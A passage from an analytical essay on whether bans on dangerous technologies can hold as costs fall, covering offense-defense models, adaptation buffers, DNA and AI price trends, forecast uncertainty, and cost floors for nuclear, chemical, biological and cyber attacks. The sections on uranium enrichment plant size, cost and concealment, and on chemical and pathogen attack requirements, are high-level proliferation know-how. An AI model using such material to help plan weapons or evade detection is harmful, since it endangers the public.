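Real systems may be far from the conditions in that row. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side puts in ten units of effort, the attacker expects 9.9 zero days, only 0.1 fewer than if the defender had done nothing. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued on similar grounds that searching for flaws does little for defenders, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion at low levels of effort. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which programmers do all the time. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation could favour either side in the short run, but would favour defenders in the long run if they could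 find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

They generalise the example to any attack with many points of entry. More investment eventually favours the defender if a fully defended point is almost impossible to attack and the defender can afford to fully defend every point. A country with a wall along its whole border is much safer than one with a wall along half, because the attacker goes through the gap.

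Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. In a standard model, the expected number of missiles that hit a ship is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The ship would need a solid wall of interceptors to escape this, and they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe find such a wall more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but far from certain.

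They leave attacks with pathogens to later work, which is a large gap when asking whether bans can last. A defender who prepared a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen would never finish. Clean indoor air would protect against many pathogens at once, so the number of points to defend in biology depends on the kind of defence.

Some people doubt that the balance between attack and defence ever moves much, because the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in technology. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* counters that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right, since the number of deaths also depends on how often states fight. The lack of a trend is somewhat reassuring about wars between states, but it is weak evidence about a capability that a small group could use for the first time.

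### Large organisations and small groups

Clancy models the head start for technology in general. New technologies are usually expensive at first, so governments and large companies can use them before small groups do. Because most people don't want to cause mass harm, groups that do tend to be small, and the need for secrecy holds them back further. The companies behind the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines each employ thousands of people, while the individuals and small groups who tried to make their own vaccines seem to have needed expert scientists, used older techniques or got weaker results.

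In the model, the stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate g each year. Large organisations can use each new capability immediately, and small ones T years later. Let b be the share of capabilities that protect people and h the share that harm them. If only small groups use the harmful ones, the ratio of protective options to harmful options is

(b / h) × (1 + g)^T

With equal shares, growth of 5 per cent a year and a delay of 20 years, there are about 2.7 protective options for each harmful one. Small groups gain harmful options every year, but large organisations gain protective ones at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant as long as the growth rate and the delay do. If this is right, falling costs don't make the world steadily more dangerous.

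Clancy also concludes that permanently faster science makes people safer, because large organisations get further ahead during the delay. If growth were 2.5 per cent instead of 5, the ratio would be 1.6. But this assumes that the delay, T, doesn't change. The formula given earlier implies that T shrinks if faster progress also makes each capability cheaper more quickly. If progress and the fall in costs speed up in proportion, the effects cancel, and the ratio depends only on how much richer large organisations are than small ones.

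AI could also shorten the delay directly. Clancy considers what happens if it gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that they would otherwise still be waiting for. The ratio becomes

(b / h) / (x + (1 − x) / (1 + g)^T)

(Clancy's report prints a 1 in place of the first x, apparently by mistake, since the formula should reduce to the earlier one when x is zero.) In the example, if x is a half, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.5.

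The ratio is a crude measure of safety because a hundred protective technologies are no help against a harmful one that none of them counters. If a constant share of harmful options has no counter, the number of uncountered options grows by g a year even if the ratio stays the same. The model also leaves out harmful use by large organisations. If the most dangerous actors are well-funded programmes, as Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests when causing harm takes many steps, a delay that holds back only small groups matters less.

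### Wealth and safety

Defenders also have to be willing to pay for safety. Clancy summarises two growth models, by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their welfare, while staying alive becomes more valuable because there is more to enjoy. Under fairly standard assumptions, a rich society therefore accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

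Clancy's welfare function, built for another purpose, gives a sense of the size of this effect. It assigns the average person today a yearly welfare of 2 and adds the natural logarithm of the factor by which income rises. That person would give up about 2 per cent of a year's income to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life. Someone ten times as rich has a yearly welfare of 4.3 and would give up about 4 per cent, which is over 20 times as much money.

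There is some evidence of such a shift. Jones shows that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These are correlations, as Clancy notes. They also mostly concern protection that benefits the buyer, whereas protection against a pandemic or a war benefits people who didn't pay for it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others, however rich it becomes.

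In Jones's model, growth and safety compete for inventors, but growth isn't dangerous in itself. Aschenbrenner assumes that a larger economy faces more risk each year, all else equal. Faster growth can still be safer in his model, because society can afford to spend heavily on protection sooner. He later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell. The survival formula for bans shows how faster growth could be safer. A risk of 1 per cent a year for 50 years leaves a 61 per cent chance of survival. If faster growth raised the risk to 1.5 per cent a year but ended the dangerous period after 25 years, the chance would be 69 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, the advantage would disappear. The argument also depends on the dangerous period ending, which can happen only if there is protection to buy.

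### Preparing during the buffer

Several writers on AI policy conclude that societies should focus on preparing for a capability's spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, answers an argument much like the five steps, applied to AI that helps terrorists attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons. She thinks making the most of adaptation buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

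*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. In the basic model, adaptation leaves N unchanged and makes breaches rarer or less damaging. The paper argues that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

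The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience to nonproliferation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes what nuclear nonproliferation has required, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Published software has no such bottleneck, though training the largest models still takes many advanced chips.

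Pilz and colleagues want preparation too, but they would also restrict laboratory equipment and screen DNA orders, so that knowledge from a widely available model would be harder to use. If a capability strongly favoured attackers, they think governments might have to limit its development and spread. Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describes limits on irresponsible actors' access to computing power as a way to buy time.

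AI companies have begun to use the buffer deliberately. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a select group of companies access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model through its Daybreak programme. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, puts some fast-following developers six to nine months behind the frontier, partly because they train their models on the outputs of the leading ones. (The measured lag of openly available models comes up later, with the evidence on restored barriers.)

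Whether six to nine months is enough depends on the defence. The table compares three hypothetical defences with assumed speeds. Each takes some time to build, and then a fixed share of those still unprotected adopt it every month.

| Defence | Time to build | Monthly adoption | Unprotected after 6 months | After 9 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic software update | 1 month | one half | 3% | 0.4% | almost none |
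| Update that each user must install | 2 months | one fifth | 41% | 21% | 0.7% |
| New physical product | 12 months | one tenth | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Three extra months halve the unprotected share for the update that users install themselves, but make no difference for a product that doesn't exist yet. Leicht expects defenders to resolve cyber risks quickly and thinks biological ones might take another few weeks. A few weeks seems optimistic if the defence is a vaccine or new equipment for buildings. Even 3 per cent unprotected may be too many, because an attacker who can choose targets will look for those.

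The comparison also suggests that restriction and preparation conflict less than the debate implies. With a nine-month buffer the physical product is useless, but an input control that extended the buffer to 24 months would leave time to deploy most of it.

### Where preparation fails

Extra time doesn't help if nobody knows how to make a defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Clancy expects science to respond quickly to new dangers, and the record partly supports him. Covid-19 had more clinical trials than its potential death toll would have predicted, based on other diseases, and vaccines arrived within a year. Funding for the American institute that studies infectious diseases grew greatly in the 1980s in response to AIDS, but there is still no vaccine against HIV.

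Preparation also fails if society can't survive the first attack. Clancy is optimistic partly because there could be a "warning shot", an engineered pandemic that people live through and learn from. He notes that forecasters think this much likelier than one that nobody survives, though the comparison depends on how far one trusts such forecasts. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario has no warning shot. Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside the advantage of striking first, so their result that defenders eventually gain doesn't cover a surprise attack that destroys the defender's means of responding. The growth models have the same weakness, since a society has to live through the dangerous period before its wealth can protect it.

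Defenders may also fail to adopt a defence that exists. Developers may have little commercial reason to build protective tools, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay for them. Some tools need access to sensitive networks or private messages, which the law may not allow. Leicht adds that only a limited selection of American companies had early access to Mythos. Running the best models takes scarce computing power, so developers can't serve everyone even when security allows it. A hospital or government outside the chosen group may have no buffer.

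Having plans on paper may not help much either. Clancy cites Omberg and Tabarrok (2022), who compared countries' deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic with a 2019 preparedness index. Almost none of the index's measures of prevention, detection, response or health-system capacity were related to deaths. Countries whose governments were generally better at carrying out their policies vaccinated the first tenth of their population sooner and had fewer excess deaths, although Clancy warns that none of these results is particularly robust.

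## Price records: what has become cheaper, and how fast

The models so far assume that costs fall. In the illustrative example the cost halves every two years for 20 years, and most of the results follow from that assumption. Price records show how fast some real technologies have become cheaper, how steadily, and for how long. Almost all of these records cover an input or a service that people buy for legitimate reasons, since hardly anyone publishes a yearly price for a harmful capability. They are therefore only indirect evidence for the first step of the argument, that the cost of a fixed harmful capability falls.

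### Reading DNA

One of the longest price records is for DNA sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical units (bases) in DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute collected costs from the sequencing centres it funds. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* republishes the figures for 2001 to 2022 without adjusting them for inflation. Over those years the estimated cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million to around $1,000 or less. If it had halved every two years, it would still have been near $70,000 in 2022.

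NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, instruments, overheads and the first stage of data processing. They leave out quality control, the development of better methods, and later analysis such as assembling and interpreting the sequence. NHGRI estimates the cost of a whole genome from the cost per million bases, assuming that a genome has three billion bases and that the machines must read each base between 6 and 30 times, depending on the type of machine. Since 2008 the estimate has also assumed that scientists already have a reference genome to compare the results with. Without one, the machines would need to read each base more times.

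The cost of DNA sequencing has not fallen steadily. Biocompare's *Cutting the Cost of Sequencing* cites NHGRI figures of about $1,000 per million bases in 2004, $0.10 in 2011 and nearer $0.01 some years later. The price therefore fell 10,000-fold in seven years and then only about tenfold. Most of the drop came when sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines, a change NHGRI dates to January 2008.

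### Writing DNA

The price of making DNA to order has fallen much more slowly than the price of reading it. The biotechnology analyst Robert Carlson compiled the best-known price record, which he began in 2000 by telephoning laboratories and searching technical notes. The table gives some of his prices per 1,000 bases. Oligonucleotides, or oligos, are short strands of DNA. Manufacturers traditionally made them in glass columns and joined them together to build genes.

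| Year | Reading DNA | Oligos made in columns | Whole genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $50 | $150 | $4,000 |
| 2006 | $0.75 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 2009 | $0.008 | $80 | $390 |
| 2012 | $0.0016 | $60 | $200 |
| 2014 | $0.0016 | $60 | $150 |
| 2017 | – | $50 | $20 |

Between 2003 and 2014 the price of reading DNA fell about 31,000-fold, with an average halving time of nine months. The price of synthetic genes fell 27-fold, halving every two years and four months on average, and the price of column-made oligos fell 2.5-fold, halving on average about every eight years. A forecast that applied a single trend to all three would be wrong about at least two of them.

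(The table omits the price of reading after 2014 because Carlson's figure drops 1,000-fold in 2015, which looks like a slip or a change of basis. At that price a human genome would cost about $5. At $0.01 per million bases, reading one 30 times over costs about $900.)

The three prices also slowed at different times. Reading got no cheaper between 2012 and 2014, while the price of genes fell by a quarter. Genes then became more than seven times cheaper in three years. By 2016 a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a column-made oligo, which would make no sense if genes were still made from those oligos. Manufacturers had probably changed methods. They can now assemble genes from oligos made in very small volumes on arrays, according to *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), an update on Carlson's own site, synthesis.cc. An input whose price has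 stopped falling therefore limits the cost of the final product only until someone finds a substitute.

Carlson warns that these figures are prices, not costs. DNA suppliers have often sold below cost, to attract customers for other services or to keep their factories busy, and many went bankrupt. Prices could therefore rise if the survivors stopped selling at a loss or faced less competition. In a 2014 post on synthesis.cc, he relabelled his curves from "cost" to "price". The difference had hardly mattered when sequencing sometimes became ten times cheaper in a year, but it mattered once prices changed much more slowly.

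His 2025 update relies on price surveys and interviews with people in the industry. The figures for array-made oligos are especially uncertain, with suppliers' claims ranging from $0.01 to $1 per 1,000 bases. He also tracks how many bases one person can read or write in a day. For reading, he uses a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, with about an hour of human work to start each run. He has no comparable figure for writing because no new synthesis instruments or performance data have come out since 2008. He thinks productivity must have risen substantially on the machines that companies build for themselves, but outsiders can't measure it. These missing data are the most relevant ones for estimating how many people could write DNA without a supplier.

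### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. The price per token alone is a poor measure of cost, because a newer model at the same price may do much more. Researchers therefore usually choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and track the price of the cheapest available model that reaches it. This approximates how the cost of a fixed capability changes over time.

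The research organisation Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given scores on six AI benchmarks, using prices up to early 2025. In March 2023, matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a model priced at $0.12 scored higher. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. It left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer and so use many more tokens.

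*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pricing a whole benchmark run, including every token the model uses. It estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and autumn 2025. These estimates are imprecise. The price fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For a set of software engineering tasks it fell 4.7-fold, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

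They also found that high scores became cheaper much faster than low ones. On the science questions, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, their price will fall fastest soon after they first appear, which is when defenders most need time.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, part from competition and part from better algorithms. To isolate the algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many firms can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cheapest open-weight models at each level of performance became about 4.6 times cheaper a year. Hardware became about 30 per cent cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 and leaves a little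 over 3 for algorithms. But when they included every open-weight model, not only the cheapest at each level, answering the science questions became only 1.2 times cheaper a year, less than hardware alone would explain.

Two studies find much slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies the method that statistical offices use for computers. Zhu estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, relates prices to capability, and measures how price changes at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent).

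The decline in Zhu's index came almost entirely from new models, which cost about as much as older ones but perform better. The prices of models already on sale fell only about 7 per cent a year. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

Price per token may also mislead, since a model that is cheap per token can use more tokens to finish a task. Zhu's first version, in August 2026, included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November version. In the November version, two of the three series rise and one falls, but the uncertainty is wide enough that each could be rising or falling. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

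The main estimate of the price per task comes from Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI, who find that the lowest price for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
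| Epoch AI | benchmark score, per token | to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score, per run | April 2024 to autumn 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | performance, per task | since 2023 | about 13-fold |
| Du | class of model, per token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | estimated capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |

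If prices fall 13-fold a year, a use of AI that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in less than two years. At Zhu's central estimate of 1.7-fold a year, the same drop would take about nine years.

Zhu averages over the whole market, whereas Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest route to each level of performance. The cheapest route matters more for the argument about bans, because someone who wants a capability will look for the best offer. This difference in method explains little of the gap, since Zhu also calculated the lowest price among the more capable models and found that it fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on where the threshold for capability was set. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of period and from counting tokens instead of tasks.

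Every estimate assumes that a benchmark score reflects the same ability from one year to the next. But developers may train models on the benchmark questions, accidentally or deliberately, so a cheap new model may match an older one's score without matching its ability. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and found signs consistent with such training in six. Excluding those six lowered the central estimate of the price decline from 40 to about 29 per cent a year. If such training is common, the price of a given level of ability has fallen more slowly than benchmark-based estimates indicate.

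### The frontier gets dearer

The best available performance, by contrast, is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals presumably include the cost of serving customers and so overstate the cost of building one model.

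The cost of using the best models has also not fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a benchmark, regardless of the model's score, stayed flat or rose, and that testing some models on software engineering tasks cost thousands of dollars. Developers used the savings from cheaper computing to run larger models for longer. Epoch AI describes the same pattern in newer models, which can do harder tasks largely because they make good use of longer outputs, and those outputs add to the cost of each use.

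Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that AI's cost per task has risen because the tasks are longer. On tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, the models cost about 3 per cent as much as a human worker, and this share hasn't grown.

A ban is easier to enforce at the expensive frontier, because only a handful of companies can spend billions of dollars a year and governments know who they are. The length of their head start is much less certain, because the estimates in the table differ widely.

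### Drones and reactors

Small attack drones seem to have no public price series comparable to those for DNA and AI. Accounts of the war in Ukraine commonly put the price at several hundred dollars for a small drone that a pilot steers into its target by video. A guided anti-tank missile costs tens of thousands or more. These figures show that one form of precision attack is now cheap, but not how fast its price fell, because they don't track the price of a drone with the same range, payload and reliability over time.

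The price of the aircraft is also a poor measure of the cost of a successful attack. If a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, each hit costs $2,500 in drones, plus the explosive, the pilot and the pilot's training. Jamming can lower the hit rate, and parts that resist jamming raise the price, so the cost of a hit could rise even while the aircraft gets cheaper.

Nuclear reactors, which can produce plutonium, are the best-known case of a hazardous technology that has not become cheaper. American power plants begun in the 1970s cost several times as much per unit of capacity, after inflation, as those begun in the late 1960s, even though the industry had more experience by then. Changing safety rules, long delays and designing each plant separately all contributed. This is weak evidence about the cost of a bomb, because a military reactor can be smaller than a power plant and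 does not have to meet the same safety standards. But it shows that costs can rise for decades while an industry keeps building, and that regulation may be one cause.

### Do declines persist?

To say that a ban will fail in the end, someone has to extend a price record far into the future. Two rules are common. The first generalises Moore's law, originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, and says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

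c(t) = c0 × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the rate of decline. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, relates cost to the total number of units that producers have ever made, x:

c = A × x^(−w)

A is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, every doubling makes the product about 20 per cent cheaper.

When total production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = w × g, so the two are hard to tell apart. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a study that found Wright's law slightly better at forecasting. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

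The rules nevertheless have different implications for bans. If Moore's law is right, a technology gets cheaper over time even if it is banned. If production experience lowers cost, a ban that stops production also stops the decline, at least for parts that have no other use. Parts with legitimate uses still get cheaper because their production continues. Since the rules forecast about equally well, price records alone can't show how much a ban would slow the fall in costs that weakens it.

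Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how far forecasts of technology costs go wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it falls by an average amount plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks last. They tested the model on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from an earlier date and comparing the result with what followed. Once they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors for many technologies followed the same distribution, so a forecaster can estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. People tend to keep long records of technologies that are improving, so costs may have fallen faster for these 53 than for a random selection.

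The simplest version of the model, with independent shocks, gives a formula for the error. Suppose that the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, and that the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data and projects it T years ahead. The shocks over those T years add a variance of K²T. The estimated trend also has an error, with a variance of K²/m, and this error accumulates every year, which adds K²T²/m. The variance of the forecast error in the logarithm of cost is then

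K² × (T + T²/m)

In an illustrative example, a capability now costs $100 million, and its cost has halved every two years on average over the past ten years. K is 0.2, so the cost typically departs from its trend by about 20 per cent in a year.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 per cent range | Range above or below the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $18 million | $6 million to $52 million | 2.9-fold |
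| 10 | $3.1 million | $540,000 to $18 million | 5.8-fold |
| 20 | $98,000 | $4,700 to $2 million | 21-fold |
| 30 | $3,100 | $42 to $220,000 | 73-fold |

Two-thirds of the variance at 20 years comes from uncertainty about the trend. If the forecaster knew the true trend, the range would be 5.8-fold instead of 21-fold. The table treats K as known and the shocks as independent. The range would be wider if K had to be estimated from ten years of data, or if the shocks were positively correlated over time, as Farmer and Lafond's model allows.

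If everything else in the example stays the same, the number of able actors at 20 years ranges from about 1,100 to 1.6 million. The ban would have to stop 91 per cent of attempts at the low end and 99.994 per cent at the high end. So even with ten years of data on a steady trend, we can't tell whether the ban would need good enforcement or near-total control.

Carlson's data show how such forecasts can go wrong. Extending the 2003–2009 trend in the price of reading DNA would have predicted a 2014 price about 290 times lower than the real one, because that trend included a one-time switch to new machines. For whole genes, the same method would have predicted $56 per 1,000 bases in 2014, when the price was $150, and about $17 in 2017, when it was $20. The 2017 forecast was close only because a sharp fall in price after 2014 made up for a slow period before it.

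Declines may still continue. A random walk with downward drift falls on average over time, and the sequencing record contains a slow stretch followed by further falls. But the model has no lower limit, so the cost in the example eventually drops to a few dollars, less than any weapon could plausibly cost. Price trends can't show whether a limit exists, because that depends on physics and materials, which the next section covers.

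### Cheap inputs and cheap capabilities

If a project needs several inputs and none can replace another, its cost is the sum of theirs, so even a reliable price forecast for one input would not predict the cost of the capability. Suppose that a laboratory project costs $1 million, of which $50,000 is for synthetic DNA. The price of synthetic genes fell 200-fold between 2003 and 2017. Another fall of that size would cut the project's total cost by just under 5 per cent, and in the basic model the number of actors able to carry it out would rise by about 6 per cent. If the whole project became 200 times cheaper, the number would rise almost 580-fold.

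Carlson also discusses demand, noting that once a designer has a final sequence, a single copy of the DNA is in principle enough to produce billions of objects, so most of the value lies elsewhere. Biocompare similarly reports that preparing samples and analysing data can cost more than running the sequencing machine.

The sum no longer holds if a cheap input can replace an expensive one, as array-made oligos replaced column-made ones. The most important possible replacement is AI for skilled labour. If a model can do what an expert does, its falling price would lower the part of the cost that has stayed high, and the relevant curve would be the price of AI instead of the price of DNA. AI price records can't show whether this happens, because they measure the cost of reaching a given test score.

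These prices are also mostly for access to a company's service. The company can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account, so a customer who can afford the tokens may still be unable to use the model for harm. Someone running a model that anyone can download pays only for computing, and nobody screens their requests.

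## Physical and material limits on how cheap it can get

Price records show how fast a cost has fallen, but not how low it can go. Different factors set the lowest possible cost, or floor, for different capabilities. Hard floors follow from the laws of physics, so no invention can remove them. Soft floors reflect current engineering. For example, a plant may need a certain number of skilled workers or amount of electricity until somebody finds a better method. There is also a concealment floor, the extra cost of avoiding detection, which exists only because others are trying to detect the activity.

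### How a floor caps the number of able actors

In the earlier model, the number of able actors grows as the cost falls, so it stops growing when the cost reaches a floor. The table shows the illustrative example with several different floors and everything else unchanged.

| Cost floor | Year in which the cost reaches it | Able actors from then on | Share of attempts the ban must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
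| $20 million | 5 | 69 | none |
| $1 million | 13 | 2,500 | 96% |
| $100,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 99.7% |
| $10,000 | 27 | 630,000 | 99.98% |

With any cost floor above about $15 million, this ban would meet its target without enforcement. With a floor of $1 million, it would need good enforcement, but no better in year 200 than in year 13. A breach would still happen eventually, as it does at any constant breach rate.

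The cost floor matters only relative to people's budgets. If the floor stays at $20 million while every budget grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation, the number of actors who can afford the technology doubles about every 29 years, and the ban starts to need enforcement about 16 years after the cost reaches the floor. A floor that consists mostly of wages keeps the technology out of reach for longer, because wages tend to rise along with budgets.

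### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs at least several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because a chain reaction dies out if there is too little material. Producing this material is the most difficult step in building a weapon, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp wrote in Physics Today (2008). For uranium, it means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to the high levels used in weapons.

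Gaseous diffusion, the first industrial method of enriching uranium, required enormous plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp as saying that the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, had 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. In 1973, *Physics Today* reported that the American diffusion plants together drew 6,000 megawatts at full capacity, enough for all of Minnesota.

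Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning, need far less electricity than diffusion. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the measure of enrichment effort, and centrifuges take about 50, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost of one unit fell from $250 to $5. While diffusion was the only method, its electricity use limited enrichment to the major industrial nations.

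Enrichment plants also got smaller. By Kemp's account, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and, in 2014, cost perhaps as little as $20 million, not counting the rest of a weapons programme.

Separating the isotopes for a kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel has a thermodynamic minimum of about 400 joules, but centrifuges use roughly 225 kilowatt-hours, about two million times as much. The need for a few kilograms of fissile material is therefore a hard limit, while the cost of producing that material has already dropped once and could drop again.

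Centrifuges also made enrichment plants, once almost impossible to hide, very hard to find. According to Wood and colleagues, a diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre and a centrifuge plant 160, which is similar to a food-service building. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes declassified American studies, by then more than fifty years old, that warned of small secret centrifuge plants.

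A country may not even need to hide its centrifuge plant. Centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, and a plant that supplies one commercial reactor could instead make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Wood and colleagues calculate that enriching its own uranium at three times the market price would raise the cost of a country's nuclear electricity by less than 10 per cent. Many governments might consider that a reasonable price for a secure fuel supply, whether or not they also wanted the option of building weapons.

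In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that the basic centrifuge is within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research and development programme remains hard, and a few governments seem to have lacked the institutions for it. He also says that most countries with the capability stopped short of building weapons. In the model's terms, the number of able states rose a great deal, but few of them tried.

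The fall in cost has not put the technology within reach of individuals or small groups either, although many companies and rich people could afford $20 million. The model's assumption that money is the only barrier is badly wrong here, because small groups are limited mainly by the need for organisation, skill and secrecy.

Laser enrichment, which separates isotopes with precisely tuned lasers, could lower the soft and concealment floors again. The leading version, SILEX, is close to commercial use. The Australian firm Silex Systems developed it, and Global Laser Enrichment, which holds the exclusive licence to commercialise it, announced a successful large-scale demonstration in 2025. Nuclear News' *GLE and Silex announce final EIS for Paducah enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the American regulator has since released a final environmental statement supporting a licence for a plant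 near Paducah, Kentucky.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to produce enough material for at least one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Ryan Snyder based that estimate on a model and had no access to the actual design. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2016) summarised his finding as suggesting that laser enrichment may need less space, energy and skill than centrifuges, and saw a need for a formal assessment using the real figures.

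The drop may not be as large as the one from diffusion to centrifuges. *SILEX*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that there has been little independent verification of Global Laser Enrichment's claims about energy use, and considers the technology well beyond terrorist groups. NTI likewise thinks that a covert programme would still need rare expertise and high-powered lasers that many states would struggle to get. The more likely effect is that states with advanced industry could build a smaller and less visible plant.

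### Chemical and biological weapons

The minimum cost of a chemical attack grows with the intended harm. A poison doesn't reproduce and it thins out as it spreads, so affecting twice the area takes roughly twice the quantity. By common estimates, the armies of the First World War released more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed around 90,000 people, or more than a tonne for each death. Cheaper chemistry lowers the price of each tonne but doesn't reduce the number of tonnes needed, and large quantities are also harder to make and move unnoticed.

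A small group may therefore be able to afford a small attack, but an attack that devastates a country would need the resources of a state. Chemical weapons thus resemble Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes", a scenario in which a society can survive some breaches of a ban.

The quantity of material needed doesn't set a minimum cost for a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because every infected person produces more of it. The harm therefore depends little on how much the attacker made. Agents that don't spread between people are more like chemicals in this respect. The remaining costs are skill, testing and concealment. Testing is expensive because laboratory results are a poor guide to how an organism will behave in a human population, and nobody can run a trial on a population in secret.

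These costs are mostly expert time, failed attempts and the risk of exposure, and none of them follows from a law of physics. Nobody seems to have published a yearly record of them. Montague argues that one step is vastly harder than all the others, which would imply a high minimum cost, but the argument rests on judgement. Biology therefore has the weakest material limit on how cheap it can get, and the least evidence about how high its other limits are.

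### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs hardly any materials, and its main cost has been skilled labour. If an AI system does that work, the minimum cost falls towards the price of running the system plus the cost of getting access to the target.

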